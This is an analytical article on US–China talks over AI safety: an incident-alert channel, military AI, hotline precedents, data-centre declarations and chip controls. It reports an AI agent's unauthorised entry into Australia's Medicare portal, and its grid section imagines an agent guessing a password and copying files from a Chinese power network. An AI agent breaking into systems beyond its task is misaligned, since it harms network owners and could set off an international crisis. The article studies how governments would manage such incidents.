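
### From Geneva to Beijing

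Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to official AI talks when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Only one session took place, in Geneva in May 2024. Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that a large American delegation arrived with high hopes (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). The Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic question and turned the conversation to export controls. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said Chinese officials saw any American proposal to limit a technology as "a trap". They had some reason for suspicion, since the United States had been restricting China's supply of chips for a year and a half.

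In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The official wording is narrower than the Los Angeles Times's description of it as an accord to keep AI out of nuclear command and control. A military could honour the statement and still use AI to detect incoming missiles or recommend targets, and a faulty system could then mislead the person making the decision. The statement also did not provide for inspections.

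Sullivan says he urged the incoming Trump administration to continue the dialogue and found little interest. That changed when Anthropic's Mythos model alarmed both governments, and officials from the two countries quietly discussed an emergency channel before Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026) reports in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two presidents talked about guardrails at the summit but signed nothing. Washington had no settled policy to offer then, since Trump did not sign an order on frontier models until June.

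### What the two governments agreed in September

Bessent and the trade representative, Jamieson Greer, met a Chinese team led by Vice Premier He Lifeng in New York on 20 September. Bessent said afterwards that the United States had proposed mutual alerts about AI incidents that threaten national security, according to LB.ua's *США запропонували Китаю запровадити механізм сповіщення про інциденти зі ШІ* (2026). Stanciuc's *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (2026) reports that the Americans kept chip controls out of the proposal and that Beijing did not immediately say whether it accepted.

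Trump lowered expectations on the day he was to meet Xi in Washington. He said he wanted to leave superintelligence "exactly where it is" and added, "That is China's position also" (quoted in Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). Late the next day, the White House published a fact sheet announcing a dialogue and an incident channel. The Chinese foreign ministry issued its own statement on 26 September. The table draws on accounts of the two texts in Berkowitz (2026), *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*.

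| | White House | Chinese foreign ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI Dialogue |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Incident line | A bilateral channel for "SI incidents" | A bilateral channel for "AI incidents" |
| Next meeting | By November | In November |
| Terminology | Both leaders agreed to say "SI" | Says "AI" |

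The texts match on substance, so the agreement is well established. The difference in terminology is mostly a courtesy to Trump, who uses "super intelligence" for all AI. But most researchers use the word for systems far beyond human ability, so an official who wanted to avoid reporting an embarrassing accident could argue that no such system had been involved.

China's commerce ministry described the New York meeting as the two countries' "first dialogue" on AI and as part of their regular trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). That description leaves out the earlier talks in Geneva, where China's foreign ministry had led. The trade channel has the advantage that Bessent and He talk often and can both reach their presidents. But a tariff dispute could now interrupt talks about AI accidents, and neither man's department is responsible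 for the safety of AI models.

ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces. If an AI accident looked like a military attack, they might need both the military line and the new incident channel.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

Bessent set out his aims for the next round in a speech at a dinner in New York on 10 November. He said the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's ambassador, Xie Feng, also spoke at the dinner. As summarized in ifeng's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能*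 (2026), he called for wider cooperation in trade and technology but made no specific offer on AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for closer communication and coordination to guard against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). The White House had not yet published its own account when CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* appeared.

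BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) presented the outcome as an agreement to establish minimum guardrails. The phrase comes from Trump himself, who told NBC that he and Xi had agreed that guardrails were a good thing, at least on a minimal basis. When the interviewer asked what that meant, he said they had not gone into definitions, according to the Reuters report relayed by HuffPost Greece's *Τραμπ*. The next day he told reporters, "we're going to do some joint guardrails, the two of us". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) notes that he gave no details of their content, timing or application.

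One participant has said publicly that the two men liked the idea of guardrails. Xi's published words are compatible with that, but in them he promises communication and sets no rules.

Bessent made a more specific claim on 20 November, in an interview reported in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. In one version of the claim, people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes; in the other, no "major military operation" should begin without a person. The first version would cover a drone choosing a single target, but the second might not. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* found no mention of the agreement in any written statement issued after the talks, so it is unclear which version Xi accepted.

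### Did the November exchange take place, and does the line work?

The Shenzhen summit touched on AI, but the September texts promised a separate meeting of the dialogue. On 24 November, Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the meeting as scheduled for that month. UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report that names no source for the date, says both sides had confirmed it for the 27th and had been settling the agenda and participants. Bessent, Greer and He held a video call on 6 November, which would be consistent with such preparations, but Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier holds video call with U.S. treasury secretary, trade representative* (2026) gives no topics for the call. None of these accounts establishes that the teams met on the 27th.

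In September both governments agreed to establish the channel. In November Bessent said they "are establishing" it, according to a paraphrase by the Russian state outlet Sputnik (*US, China Launch New AI Dialogue*, 2026). Neither government has publicly named an office to answer it or announced a test message. Until one of them does, the channel is best treated as promised but not yet operating.

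### What an incident channel needs

The equipment for an incident channel is easier to arrange than its scope and staffing. Stephen Wu, an investor quoted by The Straits Times, asks whether an incident means a stolen model, an intrusion by AI or a market crash, and "who sits at each end" of the channel.

Analysts interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* define an incident differently. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, expects the trigger to be an autonomous agent getting into websites or other systems in either country without permission. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects a higher threshold of serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, separates accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. She would send anything affecting nuclear command systems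 or similarly important infrastructure straight to the two leaders.

Triolo's trigger would have covered OpenAI's intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, but Chan's would not. A low threshold produces more messages, some of which would embarrass the sender for little benefit, but it gives both offices practice and covers intrusions whose harm is not yet known. A high threshold spares leaders trivial reports but makes reporting depend on a damage assessment that could take weeks. The governments could use both thresholds, with a brief notice for any unauthorised entry into critical infrastructure and a call between senior officials if something stops working.

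Each government also needs an office to answer messages. In the US, this could plausibly be the Treasury, which leads the dialogue, the Super Intelligence Force, which collects incident reports from developers, or the State Department centre that already exchanges nuclear notifications with Russia around the clock. The Office of the National Cyber Director is another candidate, but Trump had just replaced its head when he returned from Shenzhen. China would have to choose among its trade, internet, security and foreign-affairs agencies. Triolo thinks the job needs dedicated technical staff, who could work within existing AI safety institutions or new regulators.

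Messages need authentication because AI can now imitate an official's voice and writing. A forged warning could start a crisis, and a spam filter could block a real one. The two offices would have to exchange encryption keys in advance, agree on how to confirm each message over a second route, and test the line regularly so that they would notice if it failed. The line should also run on equipment that works without the public internet.

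The last requirement is a rule about what the sender must disclose. A first notice could include the affected system, the time of entry, whether the agent is still running, and a contact. Technical records could follow. Triolo adds that both governments would need laws requiring their companies to report serious incidents, since officials can only share what they know. He also thinks the channel's survival in tense periods will depend on how well each side protects the information it receives.

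### An agent in a Chinese power grid

An American developer's agent could, while researching electricity prices, guess a password on a supplier's website, follow a connection into a Chinese grid operator's network and copy some files. It would have changed nothing, but it would have reached a network from which someone could cut off power to a city.

If the developer notices first, the news travels like this:

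1. The developer's monitoring flags the intrusion, or a later search of its records finds it. In the Medicare case that took 55 days.
2. Staff stop the agent, keep its records and work out whose network it entered.
3. The developer tells the US government. California's reporting law probably wouldn't apply, because nobody was hurt.
4. Officials decide whether the event meets the threshold for the channel.
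5. An American duty officer sends the notice and a Chinese duty officer confirms it.
6. Beijing alerts the grid operator, which closes the hole and looks for damage.

The third and fourth steps are the most likely to stall. The Super Intelligence Force has told developers to report incidents, but an official may hesitate to forward a report because American intelligence might be using the same flaw, or because lawyers might fear that the notice would count as an admission. A fixed deadline for forwarding a first notice, say two hours, would leave less time to hesitate.

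The developer could also write to the grid operator directly, as OpenAI wrote to Services Australia. But an email from an American AI company about a security flaw would look a lot like a phishing attempt, and a cautious engineer might delete it.

If the grid operator notices first, Beijing could know within an hour, the deadline that Chinese rules in force since November 2025 set for operators of critical infrastructure to report a serious cyber incident. Chinese investigators would see stolen credentials, traffic from American servers and an intruder that worked faster than a person. They might suspect the National Security Agency, which China has repeatedly accused of hacking. In the reverse case, American officials would suspect Chinese state hackers, whom they have accused of preparing to disrupt American infrastructure.

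Whether Beijing believes an American claim that an intrusion was accidental depends heavily on who finds the intrusion first. Suppose that Chinese officials initially think an accident and an American spying operation are equally likely, and that Washington would admit a real accident nine times in ten. If China has already found the intrusion, a US spy agency would also have good reason to call it an accident, and might do so eight times in ten. The claim would then raise the officials' estimate of the chance of an accident only from 50% to 53%.

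The message is much more convincing if it arrives before anyone in China has noticed the foothold, because spies rarely announce one that nobody has found. If they would do so one time in 20, the same message would raise the chance that the foothold was an accident to 95%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a delay in the developer's search matters to diplomats.

Details would also make the notice more credible. It could list the accounts the agent used and the files it copied, and Chinese engineers could check that list against their own records. An omission would count against the Americans. Full logs would be the best evidence, but they would also reveal to a rival how the agent works. An outside evaluator could examine the logs and vouch for a summary, though Beijing would have to trust the evaluator. None of this would rule out the possibility that an intelligence agency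 was using the company's agent as cover, but a long record of accurate notices, including notices of trivial incidents, would make that harder to believe.

The channel would work less well when Washington asked Beijing about an incident. Most of China's leading developers let anyone download their best models. If an agent built on one of them broke into an American hospital's computer systems, the developer might have no record of it, because the model would be running on someone else's computer. Beijing could honestly say that it knew nothing, and Washington would have no easy way to check.

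### The record of earlier hotlines

The best-known precedent is the Moscow–Washington hotline. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the American government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode one long message from the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev. The two governments signed an agreement on a direct link the following June. They chose text over voice to give leaders time to think and translators time to work. The line ran over a cable with a radio backup, and each side supplied encryption tapes through the embassies. Operators tested the line every hour.

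The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, first used the Moscow–Washington hotline in earnest in June 1967, when war broke out between Israel and its Arab neighbours. Three days later, Israeli forces attacked an American ship, the *Liberty*, apparently by mistake. President Lyndon Johnson sent aircraft to investigate and used the hotline to tell Kosygin why, so that Moscow would not take them for an intervention. An AI channel is meant to do something close to this. Johnson's message worked partly because it was short, came early and explained something the Soviets could watch for themselves. A hotline can also carry threats, and two days after the attack Kosygin used this one to threaten military action.

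The United States and Russia added a link for cyber incidents in 2013. In October 2016 the Obama administration used it to warn Moscow against interfering in the presidential election. The message got through, but the interference was deliberate, not a misunderstanding that better communication could clear up.

Washington's record of reaching Beijing is worse. After an American surveillance plane and a Chinese fighter collided in April 2001, Chinese officials did not take the US ambassador's calls for about 12 hours. The two defence ministries agreed on a telephone link in 2008, but in February 2023, after an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon, Beijing declined a call from the US defence secretary and said Washington had not created the right atmosphere.

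These silences had causes that new equipment would not fix. Chinese officers may lack authority to speak before their leaders have settled on a position. Chinese analysts have also compared crisis lines to a seat belt for a speeding driver, because a safe way to handle collisions could encourage American patrols near China's coast. Beijing could make the same argument about AI, since American developers would have less reason to prevent intrusions if an apology over the hotline settled each one.

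If an American company's AI agent accidentally broke into a Chinese network, the incident would embarrass the American side and give China useful information about its own network. Beijing would therefore have more reason to answer a call than it had during the balloon incident. A Chinese duty officer would only have to acknowledge a text. Reporting a Chinese accident to Washington would be harder, because that officer would be admitting a fault on his own government's behalf.

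Routine contact may also help, because people who already know each other are more likely to answer. China suspended the two countries' talks on maritime military safety in 2022, after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan, but later resumed them. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the two militaries met in Shanghai to review how well they had followed their rules for encounters at sea and in the air, according to Global Times' *China, US militaries hold working group meeting* (2026). *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues for a similar routine on AI. A government could still suspend that routine just when tension makes it valuable, as China did with the maritime talks in 2022.

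### Where the developers come in

Frontier developers have no announced role in the official dialogue. Their clearest influence on it came through a product, Mythos, which led officials in both capitals to reconsider an emergency line. Before the September summit, Stan reported that Sam Altman was expected at the state dinner for Xi, along with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Tim Cook of Apple. A state dinner gives executives a chance to talk to both delegations, but no public account credits any executive with a part in the agreement.

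The developers would still supply most of what the channel carried, as the grid example shows. They also know how to run the tests that Bessent wants to discuss, and officials who exchange testing methods without them may rely on outdated techniques. But if the companies attend, they could press for terms that suit their own products, or use the safety talks to learn about Chinese rivals. One compromise is to let company engineers advise their own government before each round but not attend the talks.

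Gilad Abiri, who wrote the Caixin article, thinks the dialogue should next take up what developers must do before they release a system. That would move the talks from handling accidents to preventing them. Similar rules in both countries would also reassure each government that the other's companies were not skipping tests to save time. Neither government would have to accept foreign inspectors, but each would have to trust that the other enforced its rules. The American testing framework is voluntary and unpublished, so Washington could currently show Beijing little evidence of enforcement.

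### Exchanging data-centre lists and capability updates

The two governments could go further and exchange information before anything goes wrong. Each might give the other a list of its largest AI data centres, with their locations and power supply, and update it twice a year. Each might also notify the other when a domestic model reached an agreed capability, such as carrying out a long cyberattack without help.

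A 1988 agreement between India and Pakistan offers a precedent. The two countries promised not to attack each other's nuclear installations, and they have exchanged lists of the covered sites every January since 1992, through several military crises. The lists protect the sites only because of that promise, and a list of data centres without one would look more like a set of targets.

A list of data centre locations could help saboteurs, and this objection is serious because some strategists propose that states deter one another by threatening to disable AI projects. Keeping locations secret offers limited protection against a government, since large data centres are visible from space and draw a great deal of electricity. The greater danger is that a leaked list would reach a terrorist group without satellites. Governments could reduce this risk by leaving out internal layouts, cooling systems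 and security arrangements, which matter far more to an attacker than an address.

Capability updates also risk helping Chinese developers, who learn partly by following proven American results. A notice that some method had worked would help them even if it didn't describe the method. They would also learn how close they were, which could calm the race or intensify it. A notice limited to the threshold and the date would reveal less than a test report, and the governments could delay it until the developer had put safeguards in place. As the leader, the United States would still usually report first and reveal more.

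Either side could also cheat by leaving out some of its computing power. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, forecast that China would get nearly a third of its advanced computing power from rented data centres abroad by the end of 2027, and another 7% from smuggled chips, according to Hindustan Times' *China plays long game on US chip retaliation after Nvidia whiplash*. A truthful list of data centres inside China would omit the rented capacity, and Beijing would be unlikely to declare the smuggled chips, so almost 40% of the computing power could be missing without any false statement about a listed data centre. The United States would also have to account for American-owned data centres overseas.

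A small trial would show whether either government is willing to declare its data centres to the other. Each could describe five that the other already knows about, and the other could check the descriptions against its own information. The exchange would reveal almost nothing new, but it would give officials practice in checking a declaration.

### The chip controls and the question of pace

Three days before Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to advanced chips and servers. The rules were aimed at Chinese companies that rent American computing power in other countries' data centres. China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures and said the rules violated the two leaders' understandings. Yet CNA found no mention of chips in Trump's opening remarks to Xi or in China's account of the meeting.

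Bessent, who leads the American side of the AI dialogue, sat beside Trump that day. His department had helped draft the new restrictions, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*. In Geneva in 2024, Chinese officials had responded to American concerns about safety by complaining about export controls. Leaving chips out of the dialogue lets the two sides discuss accidents without repeating that argument, but Beijing may still see the talks and the controls as parts of one policy.

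China held back for the moment, and on 24 November it extended its suspension of export restrictions on gallium, germanium and antimony, minerals that American manufacturers need. Zhou Mi, a researcher at the Chinese commerce ministry, said Beijing was showing "some patience" but still had many options, according to the Hindustan Times report.

Neither president has proposed slowing AI development. Trump told the leaders gathered in Shenzhen that the United States opposed any global regulation that would "control or stifle" the technology. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The clearest statement of China's position comes from Trump, who claimed in September that Beijing also wanted to leave things as they were. Xi's own remarks concern human control and safety risks, and don't show whether he would accept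 a limit that applied equally to both countries.

Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead gives him more freedom to approve talks. If so, the talks could lose support in Washington just as China caught up and the race became more dangerous. According to VOA, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, said at a council panel that September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship would allow, and that China is near enough to believe it can catch up. He added that dialogue could still help both governments understand the risks of advanced AI and build some confidence in each other.

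The trade truce accompanying these talks expires on 10 January 2027, a week after a Democratic-controlled Congress takes office. William Yang of the International Crisis Group expects the new majority to press for tighter chip controls. If Beijing responds by suspending the trade consultations, as it once suspended maritime consultations, the AI dialogue would stop too unless the two governments had given the incident line its own office.
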